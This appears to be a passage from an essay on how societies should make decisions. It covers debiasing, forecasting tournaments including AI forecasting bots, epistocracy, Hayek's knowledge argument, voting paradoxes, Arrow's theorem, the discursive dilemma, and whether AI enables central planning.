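Debiasing training helps a judge only if its effects last and carry over to problems that look nothing like the training. *Debiasing Decisions* reports that playing one instructional game or watching one video persistently reduced six biases. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single training session and tested them, without their knowledge, on a business case. Trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose an inferior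 solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. This is good evidence of transfer, but only for one bias and one decision. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018), a review of attempts in medicine, still lists transfer to real-life settings as a main challenge.

Written aids such as checklists may be more dependable than memory, because they make the judge take a step she might otherwise skip. *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019) reviews four studies, three of them on mental health diagnosis. An online course reduced error, and so did a nomogram, a chart for reading off a probability. With such a chart, the traders who neglected base rates could have found the correct 41 per cent without calculating it. Asking people to consider the opposite conclusion had no effect on their decisions in the one study that tested this.

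### Forecasting tournaments

For a book published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. But they had little reason to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and the study had no public winners. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a real competition that the US intelligence community then sponsored. Five research groups competed from 2011 to 2013 to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as a change of leader in Zimbabwe. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won.

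*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran inside the competition. It began with 2,246 volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in a team. After the first year it put the 60 best performers, the top 2 per cent, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

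The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Someone who always answers 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table gives average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

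| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last. They did not slip back towards the average in their second year, which they would have done if luck had put them at the top in the first. But they also had better teammates and worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their talent.

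It also does not show that one person can replace a group. The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10 per cent each to better recruits, training, and working in teams or markets, and a further 35 per cent to how the forecasts were combined. The method weighted some forecasters more heavily than others, discounted old forecasts and moved the result closer to 0 or 100 per cent. The last step makes sense when people hold different evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to think an event 70 per cent likely, their combined reasons justify a forecast above 70 per cent.

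Whether groups of forecasters beat prediction markets also depended on how researchers combined their forecasts. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's stated probabilities. But Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that teams beat the markets once the researchers used statistical algorithms to combine their forecasts, although none of the participants were superforecasters.

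The popular claim that superforecasters are 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts rests on an unfair comparison. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* traced it to a study that combined the superforecasters' answers by a better method than it used for the analysts'. A fair comparison gave a 10 per cent advantage, which could have been due to chance.

More recent tournaments that include AI forecasters show the effect of selecting good judges. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with 173 bots, which make forecasts using AI models. On a scale where zero matches the professionals' combined forecast, the best bot scored −4.51. Teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots together scored −0.26 in the next tournament, while all 274 together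 scored −12.08. The ten best bots' gap from the professionals could easily be chance. A few good judges did better than the large crowd, and probably better than the best of them would have done alone.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, whose forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. Markets remain hard to beat. *The copier line* reports that, of the 527 forecasters on the same benchmark, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably did better.

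Selected judges can share a bias too. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate over 38 questions, and both expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, so a panel chosen only for excellent records would have made the same mistake.

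### Why feedback matters most

Mellers and colleagues note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors also give well-calibrated probabilities. They all make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. The tournament's forecasters had the same advantage, since their questions stayed open for 102 days on average and they received a score for each one.

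Feedback lets a judge correct a bias she cannot see by introspection. Suppose her forecasts of hospital stays are 5 too low on average, with a spread of 10. She can learn almost nothing from a single result, because an error of 5 is well within her usual range. After 16 results, the uncertainty in her average error falls to 10/√16, or 2.5, so an average error of 5 is probably not bad luck. She can then start adding 5 to her forecasts, or the town can replace her. If results come monthly, this takes 16 months. If each result requires a factory to close and three years to pass, she may retire before she has enough results to detect the bias.

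Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly argues that forecasting records show skill at questions such as who will win the next election, but are much weaker evidence of skill at predicting how mass immigration will affect a society over many decades. On a question of value, such as how much illness a job is worth, there may never be a result to compare with the judge's answer. Complaints and second thoughts may change her mind, but she cannot use them to measure her bias.

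### Brennan's case for rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that knowledge should bring political power, an arrangement called epistocracy.

1. When a decision has high stakes and the state forces it on people, competent and reasonable people must make it in a competent and reasonable way.
2. Electorates make decisions of this kind.
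3. Many voters are ignorant or unreasonable, so universal suffrage violates this principle.
4. An electorate restricted to competent voters would violate it less.

Brennan concludes that restricting the vote might be unjust, but less unjust than letting everyone vote. His demand for competent decision-makers is persuasive for juries, since nobody should go to prison because the jurors ignored the evidence. It plausibly applies to elections too, because their results bind people who voted against them. But he moves too quickly from incompetent voters to an incompetent electorate. Random errors among voters may cancel out, so he needs evidence that voters share biases, such as the evidence Caplan offers.

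David Estlund, another philosopher, denies that knowing better entitles anyone to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he calls the step from "these people know best" to "these people should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his work, explains that many democrats instead deny that political questions have true answers, or deny that only a few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive.

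In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on someone, even if it would do them good. He says his argument relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. This avoids the fallacy, but Brennan must still explain what entitles the remaining voters to make laws for citizens who have lost the vote.

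Estlund also suggests that educated people may have biases that offset the benefits of their education. He doesn't claim to know that they do. He thinks it is enough that reasonable citizens could suspect it, given the history of such schemes, because they would then have no reason to accept the rulers' authority. Equal voting might also fail this demanding test, since a reasonable person could doubt a majority's judgement too.

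The suspicion has a statistical basis. Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting voters for competence will often produce a biased electorate. Suppose that closing a plant is the better policy, and that 500 voters live near it and 500 far away. Closure is favoured by 70 per cent of the nearby voters and 40 per cent of the distant ones, so it wins with 55 per cent. The town then requires voters to pass a civics test, which 300 of the distant voters pass but only 50 of those nearby. In both groups, those who pass judge slightly better than their group as a whole, with 80 per cent favouring closure near the plant and 42 per cent far away. Yet closure now gets 166 votes out of 350, or 47 per cent, and loses.

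A defender of the test could count the two districts equally, which would raise support for closure to 61 per cent and beat the original vote. But the town can make this correction only if it already knows that distance from the plant biases votes.

### Who chooses the judge

Hayek remarked that somebody must still choose the experts. That choice matters more with a single judge, because the town has no second expert to fall back on. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if obeying it makes up for people's own failings and does not leave them with very similar problems. A town that cannot evaluate studies of dust may be no better at telling a competent epidemiologist from a merely persuasive one.

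Scorekeeping is a good answer to this where it is possible. Anyone can calculate a forecaster's Brier score without knowing anything about Zimbabwe, and the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters this way. The town has no such score for questions of value. If it chooses a judge because it likes her past verdicts, it will probably choose someone who shares its bias. If the steelmaker has more influence over the appointment, the judge may share the steelmaker's bias instead.

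### Adviser, decider and final decider

People who trust a judge may give her one of three roles. She may advise, leaving others free to ignore her judgement. She may decide the question subject to appeal, so that another body can reverse her. Or she may decide it with no possibility of reversal.

Superforecasters earned their reputation as advisers, and their records show that their probabilities deserve attention, but a decision needs more than a probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. They must also decide which outcome they want, and a Brier score doesn't measure how well they choose. Power also changes a judge's situation, because a steelmaker has far more reason to court a forecaster who can close its furnaces than one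 whom nobody has to obey.

Allowing appeals does little harm if the judge is as good as her record suggests, and helps a great deal if she is not. Suppose the appeal body corrects 80 per cent of wrong decisions but also reverses 10 per cent of right ones. If the judge gets 90 out of 100 decisions right, the appeal body corrects eight of her ten mistakes but adds nine of its own, leaving 11. If power or flattery has made her worse and she gets only 70 right, appeals cut the number of mistakes from 30 to 13. A town without appeals would need to be confident that she will keep judging well once she has power, and it can't learn that from her record as an adviser.

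A final decider may also receive less feedback than an adviser. If she can appoint the people who count the hospital stays, or stop them from publishing the count, she may never learn of her mistakes. On questions of value, she would also hear no objections from an appeal body, which could at least have made her give reasons.

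## Whether the argument reaches questions of value

A judge can check her forecasts of hospital stays against the actual number, but no count can establish how much illness a job is worth. Premise 5, that the case for institutions holds for values as well as facts, therefore needs another account of what it means to decide a question of value well. Deciding well might mean finding moral truths, gathering what people know about their own lives, or treating people fairly when there are no moral truths to find.

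Three hard cases help test these accounts: a majority that approves slavery, a market that puts a rich person's whim before a poor person's need, and a compromise that nobody thinks is right.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people can make moral errors, some random and some shared, and the arithmetic of averages and votes applies to moral questions as it does to factual ones. If each voter is more likely than not to recognise an injustice, and voters err independently, the majority of a large electorate will almost always recognise it.

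But people learn much of their morality from the same parents, schools and churches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a million people's judgements has about as much random error as the average of three independent judges, plus any bias they all share. A realist can therefore explain how a huge majority came to approve slavery. If upbringing and self-interest make each voter more likely than not to misjudge it, a bigger electorate is even more likely to approve it. Asking people with a different upbringing or different interests, above all the enslaved, would help.

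A realist can also say that the poor person's need matters more than the rich person's whim, and that a price that ranks the whim higher is a bad measure of value. Compromises are harder to judge. A compromise may bring a town close to the truth about how heavily to tax dust, but if one side is right that an act is wrong in itself, any compromise over it will give a wrong answer.

Even if realism about values is true, prediction markets and forecasting records cannot help, because no later event reveals the answer. Nobody could check whether voters are right more than half the time either, so nobody would know whether adding voters helps or harms. Discussion does better because people can point out inconsistencies, although consistent values can still be wrong. A minister who calls the dust acceptable but would not let his own children live beside it can be asked to explain the difference.

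### If people know what matters in their own lives

Hayek thought that knowledge of people's aims is scattered among individuals, as knowledge of facts is. His 1945 essay describes society's economic problem as making the best use of resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A resident of Tamburi, the district beside the steelworks in Taranto, knows better than any ministry what she would give up to sleep with her windows open. On this view, an institution decides well if it uses what people know about their own priorities.

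Hayek (1944) argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that people's welfare has no single scale, because it depends on many things in countless combinations. To direct a whole economy by one plan, a government would have to rank every need of every person, which would take a "complete ethical code". No such code exists. People who mostly choose for themselves have never needed one, and Hayek thought that shared moral rules had become fewer and more general as civilisation grew. No one person could write the code either, and this doesn't depend on anyone being selfish, because even the kindest person is aware of only a tiny fraction of other people's needs.

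Hayek argued that a parliament cannot settle the values itself and leave only the technical details to planners, because planners discover conflicts between needs as they go along and create the code that ranks those needs by deciding particular cases. No parliament would think to rank Genoa's jobs against sleep in Tamburi until a shortage of coil forced the choice. The planners would then have to persuade people that they had chosen well, and Hayek feared that they would silence doubts about the facts as well as the values. In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, he wrote that directing the economic life of people with "widely divergent ideals and values" commits a government to using force. He had Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in mind, and his argument is much weaker against a court that settles one dispute about one steelworks.

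*The Constitution of Liberty* extends the argument to aims that nobody has yet. In an extract published as FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), Hayek says that new ends start with a few individuals and may in time become the ends of most people. Since nobody can tell in advance which ends will spread, he wanted people to be free to do even things that only one person in a million would try. He added that if people were omniscient there would be "little case for liberty". A post on Econlib (2017) rightly calls this badly overstated. A person may still object to taking orders from a neighbour who knows exactly what is good for her.

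Hayek also wrote that the decline of groups with "wrong" beliefs ultimately determines what is good or bad. This is a poor test of values, since slaveholding societies lasted for thousands of years. Hayek himself warned against inferring what we ought to value from the fact that our values evolved.

Markets gather some of this personal knowledge, but what people will pay also depends on their wealth. Suppose a shop in Taranto has one air purifier left. A family with an asthmatic child would pay €150 for it, a tenth of their monthly income. A man who earns 20 times as much would pay €300, or 1 per cent of his income, to keep dust off his wine collection, so he gets the purifier. The highest price each firm would pay in the tin example was a reasonable measure of what the metal could do for its business, but the highest price a person would pay is not a reasonable measure of need when incomes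 differ this much. Redistributing money before people trade would reduce the problem, but the town would first have to decide how much to redistribute, which is another contested value question.

The enslaved know most about what slavery does to a life, so an electorate without them lacks the most important evidence. Letting them vote may not be enough, because a vote records which side people are on but not how much they stand to lose. If 18 people in 100 are enslaved and each of the other 82 gains a little from it, slavery wins by 82 votes to 18. Adding up gains and losses instead would count against slavery if each enslaved person lost more than about 4.6 times what each of the others gained. But slavery would then be justified if it were profitable enough, which few people would now accept.

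Hayek's remedy was to give each person a protected area of life in which their own aims come first. This rules out slavery and lets people choose their own work and pastimes. It does not settle what to do about a furnace, because the furnace affects the air that everyone in Tamburi breathes.

On this account, a compromise may be a good result even if nobody thinks it is right. If parents care most about dust near the school and furnace crews care most about keeping their jobs, moving the ore heaps might give both groups most of what they want. But a parent can know how much her child's asthma matters to her without knowing how much it should count against a stranger's job. A town can learn from its residents what is at stake for each of them, but somebody still has to weigh those stakes against each other.

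### Scattered ethical knowledge in organisations

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's argument to organisations that develop software. A developer may know that a system keeps people's data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion, but not who those people are. A manager may know that they are vulnerable, but not how the system stores data, so neither sees the problem. People can learn from a rising price that tin is scarce, but they have no such signal when a design threatens somebody's privacy.

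Gogoll adds two obstacles to the one he takes from Hayek. Engineers are used to treating design choices as trade-offs between speed and storage costs, so they may not notice when one raises an ethical question. If an engineer does notice, her colleagues may trust her about the code but not about ethics, and refer her warning to lawyers who don't understand the code. In his example, an insurer's prices depend on neighbourhood data that correlate with race. Engineers, actuaries, lawyers, marketing staff and managers each know some of the facts needed to recognise the whole problem.

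Gogoll illustrates the combined effect with invented numbers. A decision involves ten ethically important connections between technical facts and the way people will use the system. Individual staff have the facts needed to see six of them, recognise three, and get one taken seriously enough to affect the decision. Gogoll claims that removing one obstacle and leaving the others produces no net improvement, but in his example, if managers acted on everything staff recognised, three connections would affect the decision instead of one. Three is still far short of ten, so the example supports the more modest claim that no single reform is enough.

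The paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's field studies and does not test the theory. It is also more about facts that bear on values than about values themselves. Everyone in the company could learn about the 72 hours and still disagree about how much privacy is worth.

### If there is nothing to find

Some philosophers deny that there are moral truths. Others accept that there may be some but think a state should not rely on them when its citizens disagree. On either view, people might have reason to accept a decision because the procedure treated them fairly rather than because it found a good answer.

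Majority rule has a strong claim to be fair when voters choose between two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that always gives a result (a tie counts as one), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter who changes sides break a tie. Tossing a coin also treats everyone alike, but it ignores voters' preferences.

If no answer is correct, voters have no errors to cancel, so adding more voters cannot make a decision more accurate. Vetoes and appeals keep some of their purpose, because people may want protection from others' power even when nobody is mistaken. People could also still object to a single judge because she would be denying everyone else a say, however much she knew, but that objection has little to do with Hayek.

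Slavery is a difficult case for the view that fair procedures can settle questions of value even though there is no right answer to find. A vote that excludes the enslaved is plainly unfair. If they vote and lose, a defender of fair procedures can reply that people who have lost their freedom cannot take part as equals in the next vote, so no fair procedure may produce that result. This is a good reply, but it relies on the moral claim that everyone is entitled to equal standing, whatever the majority thinks, so anyone who gives it must accept that at least one question of value has a right answer.

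Markets give people influence in proportion to their money, so the sale of the air purifier was fair only if people's incomes were fair. A compromise avoids this problem if everyone had an equal part in making it, even if nobody thinks the result is right.

### Three voters going round in a circle

Even a fair vote may fail to produce a decision when there are three options. Suppose three people must decide whether to close a steelworks, rebuild it with public money or keep it running as it is.

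| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Close | Rebuild | Keep running |
| Steelworker | Rebuild | Keep running | Close |
| Taxpayer | Keep running | Close | Rebuild |

The resident and the taxpayer prefer closing the plant to rebuilding it. The resident and the steelworker prefer rebuilding it to keeping it running. But the steelworker and the taxpayer prefer keeping it running to closing it. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although every voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18.

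Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the first vote is between closing and rebuilding, closing wins and then loses to keeping the plant running. If the first vote is between rebuilding and keeping it running, rebuilding wins and then loses to closing. A chair who knows how everyone will vote therefore has nearly as much power as a single judge, though people are much less likely to notice it.

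### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other procedure could avoid such problems. He wanted a way to turn individual rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

1. **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works whatever rankings people have.
2. **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
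3. **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
4. **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose every preference automatically becomes the group's.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that when a finite group of two or more people chooses among at least three options, no procedure meets all five conditions. The known ways around this result drop one of the conditions or use more information from people than their rankings of the options.

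| Escape | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Rely on people's preferences following a common pattern | The method may fail when someone's preferences don't fit |
| Give points for each place in a voter's ranking | Voters can gain by lying |
| Ask for grades, such as "good" or "poor" | People must mean the same thing by each grade |
| Measure how strongly people feel | Somebody must compare one person's loss with another's gain |
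| Allow some inconsistency in how the group treats ties | Every member of some ruling group gets a veto |
| Let one person's ranking decide | Nobody else's preferences can override it |

In the common pattern in the first row, options lie along a line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite point. With an odd number of voters, majority rule then produces no cycles, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The taxpayer doesn't fit this pattern because he prefers both closing the plant and leaving it alone to rebuilding it, the middle option. Discussion can sometimes bring people's preferences closer to this pattern without making them agree.

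The Borda count is the best-known points method. With four options, a voter's first choice gets four points, the second gets three, and so on down to one. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to nine points and A wins, though no voter's preference between A and B has changed. Borda is said to have answered the objection that voters could manipulate his method by saying that he intended it for honest people.

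Comparing how strongly people feel would help a procedure weigh the claims of rich and poor people, but Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Without such comparisons, a procedure may be unable to identify need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking money from Peter to give to Paul. In one case Peter is rich and Paul needs to eat, and in the other Peter is poor and Paul wants another Bugatti. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so a procedure based only on their preferences must treat the two transfers alike. Arrow's conditions allow a procedure to take poverty into account directly, but then somebody must decide how much weight to give it.

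The theorem gives little support to relying on a single judge. If she tried to construct the town's ranking from its residents' rankings, the same five conditions would apply. She could avoid the problem by imposing her own ranking, but she might not have a consistent one. In 1954 May suggested that individuals' preferences often form cycles because people choose whichever option is better by most of their criteria. One person's preferences can form the same cycle as in the steelworks example if health, jobs and public spending replace the three voters. The philosopher Susan Hurley objects that a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank the same options in only one way, so a method of weighing values need not handle every conceivable ranking. The theorem may therefore not apply to a judge who weighs values, though she must still work out how much weight each value should have.

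### When a majority contradicts itself

Groups also have trouble combining reasons. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it.

| Judge | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
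| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the premises but wins if it votes on the conclusion.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of individual judgements, give every person equal weight, and treat every claim the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group will reach a view on each claim, avoid contradictions, and accept whatever follows from its views.

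The example contains the main idea of the proof. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that there were not both. A procedure that treats judges and claims alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because rejecting the last means holding that there was both a contract and a breach.

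If the questions have right answers, a court can at least ask which method makes fewer mistakes. Suppose each judge has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise. When the defendant really is liable, the judges find him liable 61 per cent of the time if they vote on the premises and 49 per cent if they vote on the conclusion. But when only one premise is true, they wrongly find him liable 17 per cent of the time if they vote on the premises and 11 per cent if they vote on the conclusion. The choice between methods therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse, which is a question of value.

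List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase, but every premise has a two-to-one majority. If they vote on the premises, they must buy a device that none of them thinks they should buy. A defender of this result could say that the group gave good reasons for it, but the employees might reasonably reply that their agreement about the decision matters more.

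A group can escape the dilemma in several ways:

- It can hope that members' views line up. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting avoids the paradox if people can stand in a row so that, on every claim, supporters are on one side and opponents on the other. Discussion may not produce such a row.
- It can give one member authority to resolve contradictions, perhaps subject to appeal, at the cost of equal influence.
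- It can vote only on the premises. Members must then agree which claims are premises, and may get a decision they all oppose.
- It can accept only claims with very wide support. For *k* claims, contradictions are impossible if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. With ten claims this means more than 90 per cent, so the group may leave most of them undecided.

A group could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from its own judgements, but List and Pettit doubt that such judgements could guide anyone's actions.

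### Why reasonable people disagree

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people's values would not all converge even after careful thought, which suggests that these problems may not be temporary. He gave several reasons why sincere and reasonable people disagree, which he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex, and people who agree about what is relevant may still weigh it differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases. People's experiences affect how they judge, and in a modern society those experiences differ greatly. There may also be strong considerations of different kinds on both sides. Rawls concluded that lasting disagreement is a normal result of free institutions, and that a state should not use force to impose one complete philosophy of life.

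Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas, gave a different reason in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He thought that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that no common measure ranks them in every case. He did not think values were merely matters of taste. Closing the steelworks could improve health but take away work that gives people dignity, with no exact way to weigh the gain against the loss. If Berlin is right, averaging more opinions will not reveal one. Institutions could still reject options that are worse in every respect, such as a plant that is both dirtier and less productive.

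In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus drew on Hong and Page's work to ask whether diverse perspectives help a society find justice. He thought that people who notice different features of society can find improvements that others miss, but are also likely to disagree about which changes are improvements. Gaus preferred an open society in which people with different ideals live under shared rules and learn from one another's attempts to pursue them. This makes good use of disagreement when people can pursue their ideals separately, but helps less when they disagree about something they share, such as the air in their town.

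### Minorities who were right

Disagreement does not make every view equally good. Slaveholders and abolitionists disagreed for generations, and the slaveholders were wrong. Rawls's explanation of disagreement covers only the views of people who reason carefully and are willing to live with others on fair terms, which excludes many opinions that people have held.

Moral reform has also often begun with a few people. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition asking their fellow Quakers to reject slavery. Quakers in Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776, and the United States did not abolish slavery until 1865. A vote or an average of opinions in 1688 would have given the petitioners almost no weight. This counts against treating the majority's present values as the best available estimate of the truth.

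It does not follow that minorities are usually right. People remember the reformers whose causes succeeded and now seem just, but forget most of the others. Early twentieth-century campaigners for compulsory sterilisation also considered themselves ahead of public opinion. A society needs some way for small groups to argue and experiment without giving each of them power over everyone else. Hayek made a similar point about freedom of thought. He conceded that most people rarely think independently, but held that what matters is that "any cause or idea may be argued by somebody".

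A single ruler can sometimes enact a reform that divided institutions delay. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs by decree, while the United States was entering a civil war over slavery. But earlier tsars had used the same power to strengthen serfdom. If Pennsylvania had asked one judge in 1688 to settle the question of slavery permanently, the judge would probably have shared the prevailing view, and later Quakers would have had no way to reopen it.

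## Whether AI removes the need for dispersed decisions

Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot depends on premise 1, that the knowledge a society needs is scattered. Some economists now argue that AI can bring much of that knowledge together. A government with a capable AI system might know far more than a tsar, who had no way of knowing what was happening on every estate.

Martin Sandbu, who comments on European economics for the Financial Times, revived the calculation debate in August 2026. In an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he writes that AI could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy", which he thinks was never realistic before. Lange's planners would have used prices, but Sandbu thinks AI might do without them by predicting what each person wants or can produce,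 and at what cost.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the argument more precise in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model who should control the parts of a company, but they think the reasoning also applies to industries and whole economies.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a small chain of cafés. Either the headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. Ownership matters because no contract covers everything, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. Contracts also cannot specify all the effort people should make, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. People make more of this effort when they receive more of the income it produces, so the better arrangement is the one that motivates them more.

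Two numbers determine how the arrangements compare. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters can direct both cafés together rather than hers alone, and is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could obtain with her own café and no headquarters, and lies between 0 and 1.

The parties divide their income by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add when everyone joins in a random order. Three parties can join in six orders. The managers can cooperate only through the headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager joins before it, she adds only what she can produce alone. In one order she joins second, after the headquarters, and adds what the two can produce together. In the other two she joins last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés.

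Suppose an extra day's effort is worth €60 when a manager and the headquarters run her café together, and α is 0.2, so the same effort is worth €12 to her alone. If she owns the café, the orders that matter give her a sixth of €60 plus half of €12, or €16. If the headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but coordination raises the €60 to €60λ, and a sixth of that is €10λ. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is more than 1.6. For any level of autonomy, the condition is

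λ > 1 + 3α

The headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. Each café is now useless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot hand over. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has only one manager's cooperation can run only one of them, so it has nothing to coordinate. The manager's €10λ falls to €10, compared with €16 if she owns the café, while the headquarters has the same incentive either way. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination would have been.

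AI could reverse this conclusion by making the knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person has noticed. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but an analyst at Walmart's headquarters can now find this in sales data. Once headquarters can acquire a manager's knowledge along with her café, the original condition applies again.

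AI also increases how much a headquarters can handle. Suppose there are *N* cafés but the headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters needs coordination to multiply the value of effort about sixfold if it can follow 20 of them, but by only 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

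These results depend on whose knowledge AI makes easier to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if AI can transfer headquarters' knowledge to managers, decentralisation may become possible where it was not before. A café manager with a good AI system might negotiate with suppliers as well as head office does. Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* describes a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating as prices change, decisions the family could hardly have made itself. AI can therefore make local decisions easier as well as central ones, and we cannot tell from the model alone which effect will be larger.

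### The evidence from shops

Retailers were moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its shops by satellite in 1987, and its central managers chose what each shop would stock.

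Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent, and that companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. These findings fit their theory but are weak evidence for it, because the studies mostly show correlations and a company can own thousands of shops while letting each manager choose the stock.

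Planning a company also differs from planning an economy. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an argument from the American economist Murray Rothbard, who extended Mises's reasoning to firms. Walmart can judge whether its lorries are worth running because other companies sell haulage at a market price. A firm that owned everything would have no outside prices to compare with its costs. Walmart's success therefore shows that a very large organisation can plan within a market, which is not enough to support Sandbu's argument.

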